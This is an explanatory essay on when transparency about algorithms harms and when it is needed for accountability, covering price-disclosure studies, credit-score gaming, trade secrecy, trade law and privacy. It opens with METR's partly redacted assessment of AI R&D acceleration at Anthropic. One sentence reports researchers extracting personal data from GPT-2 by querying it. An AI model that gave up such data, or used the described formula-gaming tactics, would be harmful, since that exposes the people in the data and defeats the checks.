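METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms of access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

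Readers can examine the benchmark scores METR published, which suggest that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. But that estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. To accept the overall conclusion, readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different figure.

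METR's access let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company had written privately, and querying the models could not have revealed the difference. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more hesitant private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already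 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A congressional committee could then ask a second team to review the same evidence confidentially and publish only whether it agrees with METR.

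## When does transparency do harm?

Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence out of the published report because other developers could have used it. Businesses raise similar objections to many transparency requirements, and they are sometimes right. Disclosure can help sellers keep prices high, make it easier to cheat a formula, let competitors copy what a company invested in developing, or expose someone's private life. Most of this harm comes from making information public, so these objections are weaker when only a regulator sees it.

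### Sellers who watch each other

In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices builders actually paid for ready-mixed concrete. Producers had public list prices but gave secret discounts averaging more than a quarter of the list price. The authority hoped that builders who knew about the discounts would shop around. It collected invoices from 18 plants and published each plant's average and lowest prices for two grades of concrete, with a delay of about three months.

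*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that ready-mixed concrete prices in Denmark rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year after the competition authority began publishing the prices individual firms charged. General inflation was 1 to 2 per cent. The authority published the first figures on 8 April 1994, and between April and July prices at four plants in and around Aarhus rose by 20 to 25 per cent. Those plants' prices had varied by up to 30 per cent around their average, but later came within about 2 to 4 per cent of it.

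A secret discount is profitable because rivals are slow to notice it. In the example of the two headphone shops from the discussion of collusion, a shop that cuts its price from €94 to €89 earns an extra €184 a day until its rival responds, and the price war that follows costs it €121 a day. If the rival takes a week to notice, the shop gains €1,288, and the price war must last 11 days to wipe out that gain. If the rival notices after one day, a two-day price war is enough. Published prices shorten the delay, which makes discounts less attractive.

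Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations for the rise. Builders were busier in 1994, but concrete production was still below its 1991 level and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. The price of cement, the most important ingredient, fell. But the researchers had no figures from regions where prices were not published, and the authority refused to give them its earlier data. The authority stopped publishing the prices in December 1996.

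A study of Chilean petrol stations provides better evidence. From March 2012 stations had to post each price change on a government website within 15 minutes. The website covered Santiago first and the whole country by July, so *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) could compare stations that had joined with stations that hadn't yet. Margins (the retail price minus taxes and the wholesale price) rose by 9 per cent on average. They rose by about 12 per cent in the poorest areas and fell by 4 per cent in the richest.

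The difference seems to depend on how many drivers looked up prices. A price cut attracts more customers if drivers can see it, which makes cutting worthwhile even when rivals react quickly. Luco used data from a phone app and found that margins rose least, and sometimes fell, where people searched most. This part of the evidence is only a correlation, and the app's records don't show whether a search came from a driver or from a station manager checking on rivals.

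Publication can also lower prices. Germany has required petrol stations to report price changes in real time since 2013. *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026) studies the effect. In a summary of the research, Montag reports that petrol became 4 to 6 cents a litre cheaper and diesel 2 to 4 cents cheaper, judging by a comparison with France. Those are large effects, since stations' margins were only around 10 cents. German stations already knew each other's prices, so the rule mostly informed drivers, who could see the prices on dozens of apps and websites. Montag concludes that publication is most likely to help when buyers know little, sellers already know a lot and at least three sellers compete.

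By that test, publishing prices that already appear on a shop's website does little harm, because rivals' software can read them there. Personalised prices are more like Danish concrete prices. If a regulator published what each shop's customers actually paid, rivals would learn about discounts they can't currently see.

### Publishing the pricing rule

A pricing rule can reveal more than a price because rivals can use it to predict what the shop will do next. Suppose a headphone shop announces that its software matches any lower price within an hour. A rival that cuts its price to €89 now gains only about €8 before the shop responds, so it will probably keep its price unchanged. In experiments, pricing programs needed many rounds to learn that a rival would retaliate, but they would know this at once from the announcement.

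The closest real example is also from German petrol stations. In May 2015, Shell promised to match competitors' prices for customers with its loyalty card. In the following weeks, stations repeatedly raised prices by 3 cents at around noon. Cabral, Duerr and colleagues argue in *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion* that the promise made these attempts at tacit collusion possible.

Since 1 April 2026, German law has made part of the pricing rule predictable by allowing petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no clear effect on diesel. The study is weak evidence about the long run because it covers only two weeks either side of the change, during an oil crisis, and has no comparison group.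 In September, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that prices had not fallen as hoped and that the noon rule was on the agenda of the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament.

Neither case involved a company publishing its algorithm. Disclosing a pricing rule seems most dangerous when there are few sellers, the rule specifies exactly how the seller reacts to rivals, and the seller can't quietly change it. A rival learns very little from a notice that prices depend on purchase history and time of day. Disclosing some rules could increase competition. If a shop reveals that it never sells below €79, a rival can charge €78 knowing the shop won't undercut it.

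Regulators can reduce the risk by publishing only low prices. Austria shows drivers only the cheaper half of stations, according to Jung and colleagues, so a station has to keep its price down to appear. *Market Transparency and Consumer Search* (Martin, 2020) used a model of the German market and estimated that showing only the cheapest 20 per cent of prices would be best for consumers, reducing their spending by 1.2 per cent.

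Hiding information from sellers can backfire too. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol market where one company lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. Competition weakened, apparently because a company that couldn't follow its rivals closely was in effect committed to its own higher price.

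### People who adapt to the formula

Gaming a formula means changing what it measures without changing what it is meant to predict. Suppose the lender publishes the points score described earlier, in which more points mean more risk, and refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20 per cent. One applicant gets two points for owing more than half of her card limit and two for having only new accounts. Her total of four points means a risk of 38 per cent, so the lender refuses her.

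If she pays down the card, her total falls to 2 and her predicted risk falls to 18 per cent, so she passes. She also has less to repay each month, which probably makes her a safer borrower. Publication has improved her behaviour, and the lender benefits too.

She could instead open accounts she doesn't need until she has ten in good standing, which takes off two points. The applications would add a point, but only for six months. She would then pass with the same debts and much the same chance of default. Suppose 50 people like her join 100 ordinary applicants who score 2. About 18 of the 100 and about 19 of the 50 will default, so the rate for the whole group is about 25 per cent. The lender would have to refuse everyone with that score, including the 100 who never tried to cheat.

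American lenders have faced this problem. When a cardholder adds someone to an account as an authorised user, that person can inherit the account's good history, and companies began to sell places on strangers' cards. In 2007 Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO score, announced that the next version of the score would ignore authorised-user accounts. It reversed the decision the following year because the change would also have hurt genuine family members, and it tried to detect the purchased places instead.

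Sellers adapt in the same two ways. If a marketplace announces that fast delivery and more reviews improve a product's position, some sellers will deliver faster and some will buy fake reviews.

A better measure is often the best remedy. An applicant can borrow from her brother to pay off her credit card the day before she applies, but she can't easily do that every month, so a lender could use her average balance over a year. The lender could also publish which factors it uses and whether each one helps or hurts an applicant, while keeping the exact thresholds secret. But then honest borrowers won't know how much debt to pay off, while people who can afford an adviser may find out anyway. The case for publication is fairly strong for credit scores, because many of the factors describe conduct that lenders want to encourage. It is much weaker for a fraud filter, because a thief who learns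 that a shop checks orders above €500 will keep his orders below that amount.

### What trade secrecy protects

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. American federal law uses a similar definition. A pricing formula, a training dataset or a list of failed experiments can qualify. The law protects the owner against theft and breach of confidence, but a rival may work out the same formula independently or by testing a product it has lawfully obtained.

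The directive also leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose information to the public or to authorities in the public interest. A new transparency law can therefore override secrecy, though CK's case showed that a court may still have to weigh secrecy against disclosure. In the United States, the government might have to compensate the company, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosing a company's trade secrets can amount to taking its property.

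AI companies have particular reasons to rely on secrecy. Patents are often unavailable for their algorithms, and publishing a trade secret destroys it, as Tschider (2021) points out in *Beyond the "Black Box"*. Suppose a lender can spend €2 million on a scoring model that would bring in an extra €1 million a year. If it has to publish the model and rivals copy it within six months, it earns back only €500,000, so it won't build the model. But if only a regulator sees the model, the lender keeps its advantage. Protecting investment is therefore a strong argument against publishing the finished model, but a much weaker one against confidential inspection or a public list of the data the model uses.

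Tschider also doubts that forced explanations of complex models would reveal much about safety or discrimination. She instead proposes "deposit and disclosure", a system modelled on patents. Companies would share details of how they trained and built their systems for third parties to review, and black-box testing would show how the systems behave.

Secrecy protects bad systems as well as good ones. Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that proprietary algorithms are hard to scrutinize and that intellectual property law can therefore hinder civil rights. New York's DNA program, whose flaws came to light only after a court order, supports her point. Secrecy may even benefit the owner of a faulty program more than the owner of a good one, because customers would stop buying the faulty program if they knew about its flaws.

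Katyal doesn't expect much from legislators and proposes relying partly on whistleblowers. An engineer who knows a lender's model is biased can report it long before an outsider could prove it. American law already protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected offence. But a whistleblower has to know that something is wrong, and engineers working with a neural network may not know.

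### Source code in trade agreements

Some governments have promised each other not to demand source code, mainly to stop countries from making foreign companies hand over their technology as a condition of entering a market. In *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, a study for Germany's consumer organisations, Irion (2021) warned that such a promise could also restrict oversight of AI. The EU was then supporting a clause like this in World Trade Organization (WTO) talks on electronic commerce.

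In Irion's reading, a law would breach the clause if it required auditors to examine source code. A law that required companies to let auditors send inputs to a system and record the outputs would also breach it, because the clause would cover the system's interfaces too. A government could still defend either law under the general exceptions in the WTO's services agreement, but the law would have to meet the conditions for those exceptions. The study recommended that the EU drop the clause, limit it to forced technology transfers, or exempt rules on algorithmic accountability.

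The WTO clause has not survived. The United States withdrew its support in October 2023, and the text that the negotiators published in July 2024 left it out. Similar clauses remain in regional agreements, with different exceptions:

- The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada covers algorithms as well as source code. It lets regulators and courts demand both for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, if they protect them from unauthorised disclosure.
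- The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom exempts demands by courts, and by competition authorities that are dealing with a distortion of competition.
- The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since May 2024, lets regulators and courts inspect code to check compliance with the law, including rules against discrimination and bias.

These exceptions cover most of what a competition authority would need in a case like RealPage. They are less suited to routine audits by private firms or access for researchers, because these auditors and researchers are not regulators investigating a particular company. An EU consumer authority that wanted a British company's code might also have to go to court or rely on the general exceptions. The later wording is closer to what Irion recommended, so the clauses are now a smaller obstacle than the study suggested. However, a law requiring companies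 to publish their code could still be challenged.

### Personal data and attackers

A researcher checking whether a shop charges poorer districts more would want to see its full log of quotes. Removing names from the log isn't enough to protect the customers. In a 2015 study, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, without names. The places and dates of four purchases were enough to single out 90 per cent of them, and rough prices made it easier. Someone who knew where a neighbour had shopped on four days could probably find the rest of her card payments in the data.

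Averages can also reveal information about individuals. If a shop reports that ten customers in a village paid €85 on average, and a day later that eleven customers paid €85.82 on average, anyone can work out that the eleventh paid about €94. Statistical agencies guard against this by withholding figures for small groups or by adding small random errors.

A trained model may also reveal its training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early language model, just by sending it requests. Withholding the parameters would therefore not have protected those people. Developers need to remove such details before training, or test whether the model repeats them.

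Publishing a system's parameters can help people who want to make it fail. A thief who had a fraud filter's parameters could search for weak points, as an auditor does, and use one to get a stolen card accepted. But public scrutiny also helps honest experts find these weaknesses, so secrecy doesn't always make a system safer. As a compromise, security researchers usually tell the company about a fault first and publish after it has had time to fix it. This works less well for a trained model, which may take much longer to fix than ordinary software.

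### Choosing who sees it, and when

Four remedies recur in these disputes. Regulators can inspect the material in confidence. A court can appoint a neutral expert to read it and report back, as the Vienna court did in CK's case. An authority can delay publication, or publish only totals and averages.

| Remedy | Coordination | Gaming | Trade secrets | Privacy and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential access for a regulator | Removes it | Removes it | Protects them unless the regulator leaks | Much lower risk, but a leak could be serious |
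| Court-appointed expert | Removes it | Removes it | Protects them if the report is discreet | Much lower risk, for the one case |
| Delayed release | Helps only once the prices are out of date | Helps only if the formula has changed | Helps once the secret has lost its value | Helps with faults the company has fixed, but hardly with personal data |
| Aggregate figures | Help if there are enough sellers | Mostly remove it | Mostly protect them | Help if the groups are large |

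A publication delay can easily be too short. The Danish authority published concrete prices that were about three months old, and producers could still use them to see who was giving discounts. The RealPage settlement requires rivals' data used in training to be at least 12 months old. Averages don't hide individual prices when there are too few sellers. If a market has two headphone shops with equal sales and an authority publishes an average price of €89, the shop that charged €94 can work out that its rival charged €84.

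Confidential access addresses the most harms, but it gives shoppers nothing they can use themselves, so they have to rely on the regulator to understand the material and act on it. If a court's expert reviews the material instead, the losing side may also be unable to challenge findings based on documents it can't read.

Britain combines several of these methods for petrol. Its Fuel Finder scheme publishes current prices so that drivers can shop around, and retailers that sell 99 per cent of the country's road fuel have registered, according to the CMA (2026). The CMA also uses its legal powers to collect data that drivers never see. Its *Enhanced road fuel monitoring report August 2026* (2026) gives margins for supermarkets and for other retailers up to June, and combined stock levels for the largest companies in each group. These figures are at least six weeks old and cover many companies,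 so they would be little help to a station trying to match a rival's margin. Fuel Finder does show the station its rival's current price, but that is usually already displayed on a sign outside the rival's station.

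## Is transparency necessary for accountability?

Some transparency is necessary for accountability, because nobody can judge conduct they know nothing about. But the people judging often need much less than the code or the model, and often only a court or regulator needs the information. Much of the scholarly dispute arises because writers have different audiences and levels of transparency in mind.

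### What accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, the headphone shop is accountable to a consumer authority if it has to explain why people in poorer districts pay more, the authority can follow up, for example by demanding the log of quotes, and the shop may face consequences for a bad answer. A press release about fair pricing does not meet this definition because it gives nobody a way to question the shop.

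The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman who can't fine anyone may still persuade a parliament to act.

Bovens calls openness a very important prerequisite for accountability but says it is not enough, because publishing information doesn't ensure that any particular body will examine it. The shop could put its whole pricing model online and still not be held accountable if no authority had the power to question it.

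Anyone who says that transparency is necessary has to specify who must see what. Hardly anyone disputes the weakest version of the claim, that the forum needs reliable information about what the company did. The strongest version is that the public needs the code, the data and the model, and few people would defend it without exceptions. The disagreement is about the versions in between.

### Why a company's own account is not enough

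Busuioc and colleagues argue that disclosure is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. They consider it a failure of accountability when a regulator receives a company's records and ignores them, and they would respond by strengthening the regulator. They mainly object to the idea that a company's explanation can replace the records.

They point out that institutions tried this long before AI. When the European Central Bank came under pressure to be more open, it resisted giving access to raw information, arguing that transparency also meant structuring information so the public could understand it. This approach left the bank in control of what the public learned.

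Outsiders without records must reconstruct a secret model as best they can, and the company can then dispute the reconstruction. This happened when ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending.

The argument is strong because a company can mislead people without saying anything false. The shop that charged €120 for headphones could choose from five correct explanations, some of which hid the role of the postcode. But this only shows that the forum needs a way to check what the company says. An authority that could rerun the model with a different postcode would catch the omission without reading any code.

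### Checking a rule without seeing it

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. If a trained model updates itself after every decision, a published version is out of date before anyone can analyse it. People who can read the code still can't tell whether the company applied it to them.

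Their main example is the lottery through which the United States awards tens of thousands of immigrant visas a year. Suppose the government published the program, and an official wanted a friend to win. If each applicant has a 1 per cent chance, the official could secretly run the published program, unaltered, 300 times, with a 95 per cent chance that the friend would win at least once, and announce that result. The draw can also go wrong by accident, as in 2011, when the State Department had to cancel the results because a programming error had picked most of the winners from people who applied in the first two days.

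Kroll and colleagues want such systems to guarantee what they call procedural regularity, which has four parts:

- The same rule applies to everyone.
- The operator fixes and records the rule before knowing whom it will affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the outcome controls any random numbers.

The operator could prove this while keeping the rule secret, using cryptographic methods like those that auditors could use to check which model a company runs. For the lottery, outsiders could help generate the random numbers, so that an official couldn't keep drawing until the name they wanted came up.

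A bad rule can be applied consistently. A headphone shop that charges €15 more to everyone with an expensive phone can prove that it made no exceptions. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe methods for proving some other properties, such as that a lender's model doesn't use race. Someone still has to decide in advance which properties matter, and whether to rule out proxies for race as well.

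They also argue that secrecy helps prevent people from gaming the systems. Busuioc and colleagues reply that secrecy mostly protects badly designed systems, such as one that treated household water consumption as a sign of benefit fraud. People can easily change their water use, but not their past records.

The two sides disagree less about disclosure than they appear to. Kroll and colleagues concede that disclosing nothing about the basis for a decision is socially unacceptable. They suggest that lawmakers could require companies either to build in these tools or to disclose code and inputs, at least to courts. They also reject complexity as an excuse, because a company that uses a system nobody can interpret has chosen to do so. In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), Kroll goes further, arguing that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

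### What happens when people can look

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency. One is that exposing wrongdoing achieves little when no one has the power to act on it, and people who see it go unpunished may become more cynical. They would rather study a system together with the people and institutions around it than look for the truth inside it. At the headphone shop, an investigator would then ask who set the profit target and which manager can cap a price, neither of which can be found in the model's parameters.

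This is a convincing case that transparency is not sufficient for accountability, but a weaker case that it is unnecessary, because an investigator also needs access to interview staff and read contracts.

Public algorithm registers, databases in which governments describe the automated systems they use, provide some evidence. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and a 2025 survey counted 34 registers in the EU. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research on whether registers work. The most direct evidence comes from Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study of the Netherlands, which found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Watchdogs and oversight bodies found the information of limited use.

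The study also found that civil servants who had to fill in an entry reconsidered whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks. The register therefore improved their conduct even though outsiders made little use of it. A confidential file might have the same effect, although officials may take more care over something the public can read.

Governments also choose what to register. The early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers mainly covered uncontroversial municipal services and left out sensitive uses such as detecting welfare fraud. Peljto and colleagues compared two German platforms with a proposal for a national register and found gaps, particularly in information about training data and risk assessments. The proposal is a demanding standard for these platforms, since neither functions as a comprehensive public register.

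Canada's first federal register, published in November 2025, is more complete. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it and found that departments use 86 per cent of them internally. The entries describe what the tools can do and who developed them, but include little about how much discretion staff have, how they are trained or how they deal with uncertain results. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability". A person refused a benefit could learn from such an entry that the department uses a tool, but not who can overrule it. The study covered the register's contents, not how people use it, so it can't show whether the register has helped anyone.

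Companies might respond differently from governments, because bad publicity can cost them customers. New York City's experience with hiring audits is not encouraging, though.

### Rights that few people can use

Some critics think lawmakers have aimed transparency at the wrong audience. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale feared that the search for a right to an explanation in the GDPR would be at best a distraction. At worst, it would encourage a "transparency fallacy", in which people appear to have a remedy but get no real help. Their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), keeps a role for individual rights but calls for more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

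CK's case supports them, since more than five years passed between her first court victory and the Court of Justice's ruling, and few people would persist that long. But because she did, scoring companies across the EU now have clearer duties to everyone they score.

People can also pool what they learn to find patterns that no single applicant could. In 2018 two German campaign groups asked the public to donate copies of their SCHUFA credit reports, which people can request under data protection law. More than 2,000 people did, and journalists who analysed the reports found that some people had poor scores even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them.

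Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR* describes one of Edwards and Veale's proposals as partly removing transparency as a step towards accountability. That is true of transparency towards individuals, but their alternatives still depend on someone having access to the company's internal information. For example, a regulator has to be able to read an impact assessment to make much use of it.

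### Do people meet the same standard?

In a 2019 article, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. A loan officer can't describe what happened in her brain, and the reasons she gives may be wrong even if she is sincere. In an experiment published in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. Zerilli and colleagues think the law should require algorithmic decisions to be explained with the kind of reasons people give each other, not with an account of the algorithm's inner mechanism. The principal reasons that American lenders must give are already roughly of this kind.

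The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* makes a similar argument against prescriptive transparency rules for AI, quoting an investor who says that human intelligence has always been a black box. Yet it suggests that companies might need to support important decisions by complex algorithms with evidence such as measures of confidence, an analysis of errors or proof of procedural regularity.

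The usual reply is that people can be questioned and punished. A loan officer has a reason to be careful because a lawyer can cross-examine her and her employer can dismiss her. Software has no such incentive. This is a good reason to hold the company accountable for its software, but it doesn't show that the company must let others inspect the software.

Scale is a better reason to treat loan officers and models differently. A prejudiced loan officer may handle a few hundred applications a year, while a lender's model handles every application the lender receives. A model is also much easier to test, because a loan officer shown the same application again with one detail changed would remember the first version. It seems fair to require more of a model where testing is easy, but this supports access for testing more than it supports written explanations.

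How much the process matters also depends on the decision. Chesterman, in *AI’s “Black Box” Problem*, notes that regulators approve medicines that do well in clinical trials even if nobody knows exactly how they work. A criminal sentence is different because a defendant is entitled to a judgement on his own case. When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, he cited a COMPAS score whose calculation Loomis couldn't examine. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the score had not determined it, but required courts to attach a warning about such scores in future. Chesterman suggests that perhaps machines should not make some decisions.

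A headphone price is closer to the medicine, since a customer mainly cares what she pays. A loan refusal falls in between. The applicant benefits if the lender predicts accurately on average, but she also has a claim to a decision based on true facts about her.

### Making secrecy expensive

The law can make a company pay if it doesn't disclose how its system works, instead of requiring it to do so. The EU's Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, takes this approach to harmful products, including software. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

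Suppose a software update makes headphones play a sound loud enough to damage a customer's hearing. She sues the manufacturer and gives the court a hospital report and complaints from other users. If this evidence makes her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records for the update. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

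If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the headphones were defective. It also presumes that the defect caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. If the manufacturer complies, but the material is so complex that the customer would still have excessive difficulty proving her case, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

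The manufacturer can therefore keep its secrets, but it will probably lose the case. The directive's main weakness is its narrow scope. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not an inflated price or an unfair loan refusal. In 2022 the European Commission proposed similar rules for claims that an AI system caused harm through somebody's fault, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

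European judges have applied the same idea to unfair treatment. In 1989 the Court of Justice ruled on the pay system of Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer whose employees couldn't tell how their pay was calculated. The Court held that when a pay system wholly lacks transparency and women earn less than men on average across a fairly large group, the employer must prove that it doesn't discriminate. Under a similar rule for prices, if a consumer group showed from a few hundred quotes that people in poorer districts pay €2 more, the shop would have to explain the gap, and it has the records to do so.

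Companies sometimes disclose information only when withholding it starts to hurt their business. Volkswagen wrote software that made its diesel cars pass official emissions tests although they polluted far more in normal use. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, without seeing the code. American regulators then refused to approve the next year's diesel models until Volkswagen explained the results, and the company admitted what it had done.

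Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a general rule of this kind. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to serve another's interests pursues their own, and the other can't easily tell. They regard governments and some private decision-makers as agents of the public. Such a decision-maker may cite trade secrets or the danger of gaming out of real concern, or to hide a bad system. Because outsiders can't tell which, Cofone and Strandburg propose looking first at the system's errors, which a company can report without helping rivals or cheats. If errors fall much more heavily on one social group, or mostly go in one direction, the law would presume that the company must disclose more, and the company could try to rebut that presumption.

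In lending, the presumption would apply very widely. Suppose a lender earns €200 when a borrower repays and loses €1,500 when a borrower defaults. It makes money only if the risk of default is below 200 / 1,700, or about 12 per cent. It will therefore refuse people with a 15 per cent risk, although 85 out of 100 of them would have repaid. Near the cut-off, it will wrongly refuse many more people than it wrongly approves, even if it is honest and its predictions are excellent. The proposal can still work if the lender can rebut the presumption just by showing its costs.

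Obtaining the error rates is harder, because the lender would have to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid, or lend to some of them as an experiment. The lender can easily compare approval rates between groups, but a difference in those rates isn't necessarily an error.

Bans, such as those on personalised pricing, spare the public even more work. Liability, presumptions and bans all reduce how much the public has to see, but whoever has the power to enforce the rule still needs evidence.

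### Which level, and for whom

Hulicki, in *Algorithm Transparency as a Sine Qua Non Prerequisite for a Sustainable Competition*, asks whether digital markets can stay competitive without transparent algorithms. He arranges the possible rules in seven steps. For a headphone manufacturer that suspects a marketplace of pushing its products down the list, they would mean the following:

| Option | What the manufacturer could obtain | Hulicki's main objections |
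|---|---|---|
| Indirect transparency | A general description of the ranking | Nobody can effectively enforce more |
| Oversight | Nothing directly, but an authority could inspect the algorithm | Authorities lack technical expertise |
| Explanation | Reasons for a decision that substantially affects it | A brief explanation may not be enough |
| On-demand transparency | The algorithm, in exceptional cases | It may need burdensome litigation |
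| Disclosure | The algorithm and related data | Less innovation, more manipulation and a risk of collusion |
| "Smart" regulation | Nothing, but authorities would police the market with their own algorithms | Such intervention can make markets less efficient |
| Regulation of algorithms as such | Whatever the rules on design and operation provided | Over-regulation |

Hulicki concludes that fair competition requires more transparency, and he prefers explanation and on-demand transparency. These preferences are hard to reconcile with his statement that transparency without access to the algorithm would be an illusion, because an explanation doesn't provide that access.

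Hulicki bases the on-demand option on rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice and General Court required dominant companies to share protected material, such as television listings or the information needed to make software work with Windows. But those cases concerned competitors that needed the material to offer their own products. The headphone manufacturer wants to check whether the marketplace treats it fairly, so it would probably need a new law. The Digital Markets Act, still a proposal when Hulicki wrote, now gives the Commission access to gatekeepers' algorithms, which corresponds to his second step.

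The answer to Hulicki's question depends on who sees the information. A competition authority often can't prove favouritism without the company's internal records. Rivals don't need each other's pricing rules to compete, and may compete less if they have them.

Several of the apparent opponents can all be right, because they make different claims. Kroll and colleagues mainly reject publishing code as a way to prove fairness. Busuioc and colleagues object to letting the company decide what courts, regulators and journalists see. Edwards and Veale doubt that individuals can do much with an explanation.

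Experts with access to the code and records may find faults that nobody suspected, which a proof or test can miss because it addresses only questions someone thought of in advance. Experts who could read the code of New York's DNA program found its flaws. A proof of procedural regularity would have shown only that the same program ran in every case. This is a strong argument for giving independent experts access when decisions have serious consequences, even if the company can prove that it followed its own rules.

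Another disagreement is about who should do the judging. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* calls for companies that supply AI to governments to have direct transparency duties, and for the public to take part in oversight rather than leaving it to experts. Confidential inspection makes public participation difficult. But a regulator that inspects a pricing model confidentially must also be accountable, and the public can judge its work without seeing the model if the regulator publishes which companies it inspected, what it tested and what it decided.
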